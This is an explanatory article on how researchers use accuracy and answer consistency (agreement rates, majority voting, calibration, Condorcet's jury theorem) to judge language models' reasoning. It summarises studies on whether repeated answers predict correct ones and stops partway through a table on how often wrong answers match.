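# Consistency and accuracy as measures of how well language models reason when they answer questions

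## What accuracy and consistency measure

Researchers judge large language models' answers to questions in mathematics, medicine, law and other fields by their accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is how often a model's answers match those somebody has already worked out. Consistency is how well an answer agrees with the model's answers when the question is repeated or reworded, with a second model's answer, or with the reasoning the model wrote while working it out.

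Consistency is useful because it can be measured without knowing the correct answer. A doctor who asks a model about a new patient has no correct answer to check the reply against, but she can ask again. Whether getting the same reply five times helps her judge if it is correct depends on how often models repeat their mistakes.

### Scoring against an answer key

Accuracy is measured on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The key lists the answers that the benchmark counts as correct, and it can contain errors. Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of questions on which the final answer, extracted from the model's text, equals the answer in the key. Most of the practical difficulty in measuring accuracy comes from extracting the final answer.

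Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade, since a script only has to find a letter. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, offers four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Other benchmarks ask for a short, definite answer and grade it by exact match. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never right. Comparing strings character by character can reject correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2", so researchers usually run a script that first puts both into a standard form. Free text is the hardest to grade because no list of strings covers every acceptable treatment plan or legal argument. A person or a second language model therefore grades the response against written criteria, and any grading mistakes affect the accuracy figure.

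Researchers usually score accuracy by the final answer alone, so a model that reaches the right number through faulty steps gets full credit. Xiao and Zhu describe marking every step as ideal but rarely practical, because step-by-step answer keys are scarce and a hard problem has too many valid solutions to list.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's raw score *u* by the temperature *T*, so that the token's probability is proportional to exp(*u*/*T*). If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely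 as the other at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding often produces different texts from the same prompt, though in principle it should produce the same text every time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated exactly at temperature 0, roughly 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs, against about 9% with the smaller open model llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. These figures compare whole texts, and two differently worded texts can still end in the same answer.

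Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the leftover variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same question when the server is less busy.

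Usually this makes no difference to the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of these shifts across several chips and models, found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A long chain of written reasoning contains many tokens in that middle range. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that tiny rounding differences in early tokens led to different lines of reasoning and changed accuracy. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that some reasoning models do not accept temperature 0, and averages three runs at the default temperature instead. It also cites evidence that accuracy varies by a few points between repeated runs at nominally fixed settings, so small gaps between two models' single-run scores deserve little trust.

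### Counting agreement

One answer drawn from a model is a sample. The text of the steps that the model writes before its final answer is a reasoning trace. Given a batch of samples for one question, a researcher can compute three numbers, for which Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, uses the letters C, A and M:

- The agreement rate, C, is the share of samples that give the most common answer.
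- The sample accuracy, A, is the share of samples that are correct.
- Majority correctness, M, is 1 if the most common answer is the correct one and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question 50 times. It answers "12" 30 times, "14" 15 times, and other numbers five times. The agreement rate is 0.6 regardless of which answer is correct. If the answer key lists 12, sample accuracy is also 0.6 and M is 1. If the key lists 14, sample accuracy is 0.3 and M is 0.

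The three numbers constrain each other. When the majority answer is right, A equals C. When it is wrong, any correct samples are in the minority, so A is at most 1 − C. High agreement on a question therefore means that the model is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on it. If the agreement rate is 0.9, for example, sample accuracy is either 0.9 or at most 0.1.

Low agreement rates also need careful interpretation, because the minimum possible rate depends on the number of possible answers. On a four-option question, such as those in GPQA, the most common letter must make up at least a quarter of the samples, even if the model guesses at random. Ding notes that this minimum is far lower on the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers. An agreement rate of 0.4 would therefore be a weak sign of a preferred answer on GPQA but a fairly strong one on the AIME.

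### What can agree with what

Repeated runs are the plainest comparison. Others change something on purpose, and a model can do well on one and badly on the next.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested consistency by rewording questions. One rewrite was the contrapositive, which turns "if it rained, the grass is wet" into "if the grass is not wet, it did not rain". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but its consistency across the families of rewrites was only 60.3%. Putting a sentence into the passive voice caused far less trouble than the logical rewrites, and the lowest-scoring logical rewrite was 26.3 percentage points below it. The model's accuracy on the original questions did not reveal how often it mishandled negation and implication. Switching on its reasoning mode raised consistency to 85.4%.

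*RoParQ* (2025) measures the same property with a formula. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across paraphrases, then averages these over the dataset and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. Halving this average adds one point to the score. The standard deviation for a question is zero whether the model gets every paraphrase right or every paraphrase wrong, so the formula rewards both equally.

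Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question tests whether the model chooses an option for its content or its position. The researcher has to compare answers by content, not by letter, because the same option now has a different letter. Asking a different model changes more than reordering the options does. Agreement between systems from two companies can support an answer, but how strongly depends on whether their errors are correlated, meaning that the models make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

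Two samples can give the same answer for incompatible reasons, which only a comparison of their reasoning traces will reveal. A single trace can also fail to support the answer that follows it. To test this, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked a model to write an answer with a rationale of a specified kind, such as a right answer with a wrong rationale, and then asked the same model whether the pair fitted that description. Since a yes-or-no judgement matches half the time by chance, they rescaled the raw agreement *c* as (*c* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 therefore means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Across ten models, the average was 0.66 for right answers with right reasons and 0.58 for right answers with wrong reasons. For right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the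 newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, which is about chance.

A high consistency score does not show that a model is safe. In a clinical follow-up, the models that were more consistent with their own earlier output also repeated more of the errors that physicians had flagged.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for contradictions between a model's answers. A model that places point P left of Q, Q left of R, and R left of P has made a mistake, and this is clear without an answer key. The smaller models contradicted themselves heavily on questions about points along a line or in a plane and about family trees, and even the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini sometimes did so. This is one of the few cases in which a consistency check proves an error, although it does not show which answer is wrong.

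The last kind of consistency is agreement between agents. An agent is one running copy of a language model with its own prompt, and sometimes its own role, in a larger system. Several agents may answer separately, or they may read each other's answers and revise their own, which is called debate. If five agents give the same answer after a debate, their answers are not five separate attempts, because each agent has seen what the others said. Agents that agree on an answer may still give different reasons for it. Reasoning alignment is the degree to which those reasons are compatible.

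### Self-consistency, the measure and the method

Researchers use "self-consistency" for several of these things. Ding uses it for the agreement rate, Mancoridis and Hitzig for the match between a model's output and its later judgement of that output, and Lin and colleagues for freedom from contradiction. Most often, the term refers to a method of drawing many samples and returning the most common answer. So "a self-consistency of 74%" might mean that 74% of the samples agreed, or that the most common answer was right on 74% of the questions. Xiao and Zhu list the second quantity as Cons@k, for consensus over *k* samples. Calling the measure "agreement rate" and the method "majority vote" distinguishes the two, although the winning answer may have well under half the votes.

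The method goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). At the time, researchers who wanted a single answer generally used greedy decoding. The Google team showed the model a few worked examples, drew 40 samples, each with its own reasoning trace, and chose the most common final answer. They did no additional training and didn't use an answer key to make the choice. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

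For example, in one of their problems, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40, which leaves out the second stop. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

Wang and colleagues expected that correct answers would generally agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. They reasoned that a problem that takes some thought usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, whereas faulty routes are less likely to lead to the same answer. The claim about valid routes is hard to dispute for arithmetic, but the claim about faulty routes is a hypothesis about how models fail. It is less likely to hold on a four-option question, where every wrong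 answer must be one of three letters.

The gains varied by model and task. The weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems, and PaLM-540B gained 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to its text, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than counting votes equally, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its traces, whether right or wrong. How often an answer recurred across samples helped indicate whether it was correct in a way that the probability of a single trace did not. Accuracy was higher on questions with more agreement, and the team suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model cannot answer reliably.

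### Ten questions, five answers each

A made-up example shows what that reading can and cannot detect. Two models answer ten four-option questions five times each, and both get 30 of their 50 answers right. The steady model gives the same answer all five times on every question, so it is always right on six questions and always wrong on four. The variable model is right all five times on two questions, four times on two, three times on two, twice on three, and never on the last, where it gives the same wrong answer every time.

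| | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 6 questions | 2 questions |
| Consistently wrong | 4 questions | 1 question |
| Mixed | 0 questions | 7 questions |
| Correct samples | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Mean agreement rate | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60% | 70% |

The variable model's last two figures depend on how its wrong answers are distributed among the options. It answers three questions correctly in two of five samples. Suppose that on one of these questions the three wrong samples give three different answers, so the correct answer wins with two votes, and that on the other two questions the three wrong samples give the same answer, which wins. Voting then raises the model's accuracy to 70%. Voting doesn't change the steady model's answers, because all its samples for a given question are the same.

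Without the answer key, a user can still see which seven questions the variable model answered inconsistently, and a careful user would double-check them. The steady model gives the same answer all five times on each of the ten questions, so its agreement rate is 1 both on the six it gets right and on the four it gets wrong. No calculation on the samples alone can tell these two groups apart, and more samples would not help if the model kept answering the same way.

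Real models come close to both extremes. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked 26 small and medium-sized open models each question ten times and called a question consistent if at least nine answers matched. The models mostly replied with just a letter and no written reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options, mixtral-8x7b-instruct at a temperature of 0.3 was consistently right on 70% of questions and consistently wrong on 29%. Its answers were mixed on only about 1%, which makes it close to a perfectly steady model.

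A model's consistency can fall sharply while its accuracy changes little. Raising the temperature of the smaller deepseek-llm-7b from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered its accuracy only from 48.5% to 46.5%, but the share of consistent questions fell from 74% to 34%. At 1.0, its overall score varied little between the ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, even though two thirds of the questions had mixed answers. Of the consistent answers, 71% were right at 1.0, compared with 55% at 0.3.

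Pinhanez and colleagues did not find that improvement in most of the models they ran on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. At the lowest temperature, BioMistral-7B, which its developers had tuned on medical text, was consistently right on 25% of the questions and consistently wrong on 49%, so its consistent answers were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

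## When agreement among repeated answers predicts a correct one

A model that gives several different answers to one question must be wrong in some of them, so disagreement limits accuracy. If a question has a single correct answer, that answer's share of the samples can be no larger than the share of the most common answer. Sample accuracy therefore cannot exceed the agreement rate:

A ≤ C

If the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples, at most 40% of the samples are correct. The same limit applies to averages, so a model with a mean agreement rate of 70% on a benchmark has a mean sample accuracy of at most 70%. There is no matching lower limit, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

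The bound applies to single samples, not to the majority vote. A model with an agreement rate of 0.4 on every question could still get every majority vote right if the most common answer, with 40% of the samples, was always correct. Low agreement therefore means that a single sample is unreliable, but the majority vote may still be right.

### What a vote converges on

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group's vote is more reliable than one person's. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes his setting, in which voters choose between two options and each independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Condorcet used this result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, to argue for letting more people take part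 in decisions.

Repeated answers from a language model can be treated as votes. Suppose a model answers a two-option question five times independently, with a 60% chance of being right each time. The majority is right if three, four or five answers are right. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, that probability falls to 0.317, so the majority is less accurate than a single answer.

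The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) adds two voters at a time, which makes it easy to see why one half is the turning point. Two extra votes can change the result only if the first *n* votes (an odd number) were one vote apart and both new votes go to the losing side. The chance of a correct majority changes by

(2*p* − 1) × (*n* choose (*n* + 1)/2) × (*p*(1 − *p*))^((*n* + 1)/2)

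Only the factor 2*p* − 1 can be negative, which happens when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.6, the chance that the majority is correct rises from 0.6 with one vote to 0.648 with three, 0.683 with five and about 0.98 with 101. At *p* = 0.4, it falls from 0.4 to 0.352, 0.317 and about 0.02 for the same numbers of votes.

With more than two options, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows that, as the number of independent votes grows, the chance that the correct option wins approaches 1 if it is the most probable option, and 0 if some wrong option is more probable. If several options tie for most probable, each is equally likely to win.

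How the wrong answers are distributed therefore matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If it answers five times and the most common answer is chosen, with ties broken at random, the chosen answer is correct about 60% of the time. If all the wrong samples gave the same answer, the chosen answer would be correct only 32% of the time, even though each sample would still have a 40% chance of being correct.

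Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on how fast a vote settles. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the correct answer, *p*₂ that of the most common wrong answer, and *m* the number of possible answers. If *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂, a vote over *b* samples goes wrong with a probability of at most

(*m* − 1) × (1 − (√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)²)^*b*

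In the example with six wrong answers, this comes to 6 × 0.9^*b*, or about 3% at 50 samples. When the most probable answer is wrong, the chance that the vote is right shrinks exponentially in the same way.

Li and Long sampled nine answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and counted the votes. A wrong answer won on 28.4% of the problems for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and on 27.2% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In most of these cases, none of the nine samples was correct. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of all problems. Li and Long cut off each solution at 1,024 tokens, which may have caused some of the failures.

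Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately, so a model's average accuracy does not determine whether voting helps. The steady model in the earlier ten-question example averaged 60%, and voting did not change that because *p* was 1 or 0 on every question. Voting helps on questions where the correct answer is the most probable but not certain, and it hurts where a wrong answer is the most probable but the model is sometimes right.

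### When the total rises and most questions get worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting over repeated answers lowers accuracy. He drew at least 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared a 64-sample vote with a single sample on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. He had developed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and registered his predictions before analysing the other 151, which showed similar rates.

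Voting lowered accuracy on more questions than it raised it, but total accuracy still went up, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger on average. A vote over many samples pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If the correct answer has 30% of the samples and a wrong one has more, voting lowers accuracy on that question by about 30 points. If the correct answer leads with 40%, voting raises accuracy by about 60 points. On a four-option question, the loss can't be much more than 50 points, because an answer with over half the samples always wins the vote. The gain can approach 75 points, because an answer can lead with just over a quarter of the samples. The largest losses Bahuguna found were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

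His headline percentages include every drop in accuracy, however small. A question where voting lowers accuracy from 2% to zero counts the same as one where it lowers accuracy by 47 points. Voting still gave a higher total score on the full benchmark, but on the 151 registered questions alone, Qwen's total was 31.8% with or without it.

The gains would be much larger if a user could tell which questions to vote on. Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised Qwen's score to 48.6%, although Bahuguna estimates that part of this gain comes from choosing and scoring on the same samples. To get some of the gain without the key, he drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. This rule scored 36.8%, about the same as always voting over 64 samples, with 63% as many samples.

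The rule failed because agreement separated right from wrong answers poorly. When at least three quarters of Qwen's sampled answers agreed, the most common answer was correct on 52.5% of questions, compared with 27.7% when between half and three quarters agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 33.3%, so its strongest agreement predicted a correct answer no better than weaker agreement did. Llama's single answers were barely more accurate than random guessing, so Qwen's results are more informative. Bahuguna withdrew an earlier explanation of why the rule failed and now leaves the question open.

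He also checked whether the probability Qwen assigned to its final letter could identify the correct samples within a question, and it couldn't. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically favored its chosen letter over the next option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. The reasoning seems to settle the answer before the model writes the letter, so near-certainty at that point is no reason to trust one sample over another.

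### How well agreement ranks answers

Ding tested agreement as a confidence score on a larger scale. In that study, 53 students in a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers to each of their assigned questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME, for 265,000 answers in all. They used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1: nano (the smallest), mini and the full model. Each student compared either two model sizes or mini's answers with and without instructions to reason step by step.

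The main measure was the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was correct. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that agreement does not help rank the questions by whether that answer is correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on the AIME. The voting arithmetic would suggest a difference in this direction, because wrong answers can scatter much more widely on the AIME.

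The results on GPQA show how little agreement can be worth even when there is a lot of it:

| Model on GPQA | Mean agreement rate | Majority vote correct | Correct when agreement is at least 0.8 | Rank correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 64% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
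| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, with an agreement rate of 0.8 or more on 77% of its GPQA entries. Its majority vote was right on 52% of those entries, only slightly above the 48% it got right across all entries. When mini reasoned step by step, its majority vote was right on 72% of the entries with that level of agreement, compared with 58% of all its entries.

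The last column gives the expected calibration error, which measures how far confidence scores are from the actual frequency of correct answers. To compute it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers. For example, if answers with a score of about 0.9 are right 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.3. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. When scores are too high in nearly every bin, the calibration error is close to mean confidence minus accuracy. For GPT-4.1, that difference is 0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41, the same as the calibration error in the table.

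A large calibration error is easier to repair than a low rank correlation. Agreement rates were never meant to be probabilities of being correct. Someone with an answer key for a few hundred similar questions could find, for example, that answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 are right about half the time, and relabel the scores to match. Relabeling would improve calibration but leave the questions in the same order, so a user would be no better at choosing which answers to trust.

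A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes when a researcher keeps only the answers with the highest agreement. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. With a useful score, risk is low when only a few answers are kept and rises as coverage grows. Keeping only GPT-4.1's answers with an agreement rate of at least 0.8 drops 23% of them and lowers the error rate from 52% to 48%. The same cutoff for mini with step-by-step reasoning drops 41% and lowers the error rate from 42% to 28%. Ding's full curves put the models in the same order, with GPT-4.1 the worst and mini with step-by-step reasoning the best.

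Part of the agreement on GPQA reflected the position of the options more than their content. Ding asked each of 48 questions 50 times in the original option order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. For mini, the most common answer had the same content in all three orders on just 35% of questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models picked option D about 15% or 16% of the time, whichever answer was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, but with only 48 questions the uncertainty ranges overlap. Samples drawn in a fixed order can all share a preference for one position, so their agreement can overstate how consistently the model favors the answer's content. Shuffling the options before each sample would remove some of this agreement.

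Other confidence signals were not clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding compared mini's agreement rate with its stated confidence from 0 to 100, and with the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. The rank correlations with majority correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability of "True". Stated confidence had the best risk-coverage result, but the software could read a rating for only 39 questions, and those happened to be a favourable subset. Combining the signals reduced the calibration error to 0.13. Fifty questions are too few to rank the methods reliably.

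Ding repeated the GPQA test on three Claude models from Anthropic, with 10 samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached an agreement rate of at least 0.8 on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rank correlation, 0.74 compared with 0.44, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet's majority vote was also more accurate, at 63% compared with 58%, but that is a difference of only two questions. The results support the finding that more agreement need not mean more accuracy, but the test is too small to establish that agreement is generally worst at predicting correct answers in the largest model of a family.

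The main data set has weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which exact version of each model they used. Ding later reran 48 questions on recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's but were no more accurate. Some GPQA questions may also have the wrong answer in the key, in which case a correct consensus would be marked wrong. None of the GPT-4.1 models was trained to reason at length before answering, as most leading models now are, and all of them are far behind the models of late 2026.

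### Where agreement is useful

Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling than for judging whether an answer is right. In Ding's simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed cut the average number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate. Li and Long found a similar reduction with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They stopped once one answer led by three votes, or after nine samples, and matched the accuracy of a 17-sample vote with 21% of the tokens. Such rules only need early agreement to predict which answer would win a longer vote, which it does well even when that answer is wrong.

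Using agreement to decide which questions to send to a stronger model is riskier. In Ding's simulation, a cheaper model answered first and sent the questions on which its samples disagreed to a more expensive model. This scored at most 36% on GPQA, slightly better than the 34% from passing on questions at random, but using mini for every question would have scored 40%. The expensive model was the full GPT-4.1, which cost more than mini but was no more accurate in these runs, so price was a poor guide to which model should get the hard questions.

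Voting reliably helps some models on mathematics. Li and Long compared nine-sample votes with single samples on the same problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting was better on both GSM8K and MATH-500 by a statistically clear margin. For the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, the difference was too small to tell which was better. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) suggests a similar pattern in a comparison of the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help about three times as much with reasoning off.

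The best evidence that agreement can rank answers usefully comes from finance. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on professional finance exam questions and a set of calculations on company reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored how well the answers to the original and its variants agreed. This is a harder test than repeatedly sampling answers to one prompt. Answers with a consistency score below 0.8 had 8.2 times the odds of being wrong.

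Their counts also show why such a strong signal still misses most errors. About 90% of the 23,170 results had a score of 0.8 or more, and only 5.8% of those were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. But the consistent group was so much larger that it still contained 60% of all the errors. Keeping only consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. This helps someone decide which answers to check first, but where a 5.8% error rate is too high, the consistent answers need checking too.

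### Tests on newer models

The models released in late 2026 give the same answer to a repeated question much more often than their predecessors do. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had each model look three times for the mistake in each record of an AI agent's failed task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times on 18 of 20 records, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for the older o3. These figures measure repeatability, not whether the model found the real mistake.

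*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It asked each question six times and scored the answers against a key. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.8% of single answers were correct. The chance that at least one of four answers was correct was 97.9%, and the chance that all four were correct was 97.5%. Astra's answers to a given question were therefore nearly always all right or all wrong. A majority vote can succeed only if at least one answer is right, so a vote among four answers could have raised Astra's score by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

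Voting has more room to improve the answers of weaker models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on 68.7% of single answers, with an 83.6% chance of getting at least one of four answers right and a 52.6% chance of getting all four right. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the benchmark's strictest score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time. Extra votes are unlikely to help with the questions a model always failed, however many are added. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the benchmark is not a fair sample of everyday use.

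Two models of the same generation can differ a lot in how consistently they solve the same problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of one group of engineering problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. A vote across runs could make a difference on the eight problems that Sol solved in only some runs.

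Errors on specialised work can also recur when the input changes. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage processing, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to fail on the second set if it had failed on the first, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. If errors were independent, the ratio would be 1. Repeating the task would remove few of these errors.

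Stable answers can mislead in other ways when the correct verdict is a matter of judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade AI-written research. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one of the stricter pass decisions, Astra's agreement was 100% because it failed every submission, so its consistency there was no evidence that it could tell good work from bad. In *NIBench* (2026), a brain imaging research benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached different verdicts on the same scientific claim. Each repeated its own verdict in all three runs, so at least one model was wrong every time.

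### From detecting errors to correcting them

A confidence score can identify wrong answers without supplying right ones. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) separates three uses of such a score: ranking answers, withholding doubtful ones, and replacing them with better ones. It measures ranking with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

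In tests with a small Qwen model, Sethi checked each answer by asking the same question in three other wordings and replaced the answer if too few of the replies matched it. This score ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990. But every task ended with the same result as a single answer would have given, and the method took more than four times as many calls to the model. This can happen because, in Sethi's accounting, the change in accuracy equals the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers spoiled. If every flagged error is replaced by another error, both shares are zero.

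Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, applied the same accounting to majority votes. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and took each model's majority answer from 16 samples per question. They then generated eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They counted a change from wrong to right as a rescue and a change from right to wrong as a regression.

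The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time. In the remaining cases, no method of choosing among the samples could have found the correct answer.

More samples from the same model rarely provided one. When seven or eight of the extra answers had to agree, they never overturned the vote. With a threshold of five, they did so in about 1% of cases. Having the model write programs that computed the answer worked better:

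| Programs that had to agree, out of eight | Rescues per 100 cases | Regressions per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.59 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.70 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from five to six removed all the regressions and lost few rescues. Raising it further only lost more rescues. The absence of regressions at these thresholds is limited evidence, because the unanimous programs overturned the vote on just eight different questions. Ma and Zhang also can't tell how much of the benefit came from running the code and how much from approaching the problem differently.

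Answers from a second, more accurate model corrected the most votes, about 9 per 100 cases when five of its eight answers had to agree. A less accurate second model did slightly more harm than good when five or six of its answers had to agree, and the reverse when seven or eight did, but the uncertainty at every threshold was too large to tell whether it helped or hurt.

A weaker model's votes may not help when the second model is much better. The weakest of the three, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was right on 69.6% of the questions by majority vote. Letting Qwen3-30B override it raised this to 83.6%, but a vote over the same eight Qwen answers, without the 16 from the DeepSeek model, scored 84.0%.

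## Why wrong answers agree

A correct answer with less than half the votes can still win if the wrong answers are scattered, but not if they are all the same. Whether voting works on a hard question therefore depends on how often wrong answers match.

### Measuring matches among wrong answers

The collision index is the chance that two wrong samples for the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose a model gets a question wrong five times, answering "14" three times and "16" twice. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pick one wrong sample and then another. Both are "14" in 3 × 2 = 6 of these and both are "16" in 2 × 1 = 2, so the index is 8/20 = 0.4. In general, if *n* wrong samples include *n*ₐ copies of answer *a*, the index is

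Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The measure of agreement among wrong answers is 0 when all the wrong samples differ and 1 when they are all the same. Computing it requires an answer key, so users can't rely on it to spot a wrong answer to a new question. It is useful for comparing models and benchmarks.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi used the index to test whether written reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. The test used Qwen3, a family of open models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This avoids comparing two different models, which would also differ in size and training. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The study also includes four other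 models, for a total of 74,944 samples.

| Benchmark | Answer format | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open-ended | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | Open-ended | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (another mathematics competition) | Open-ended | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
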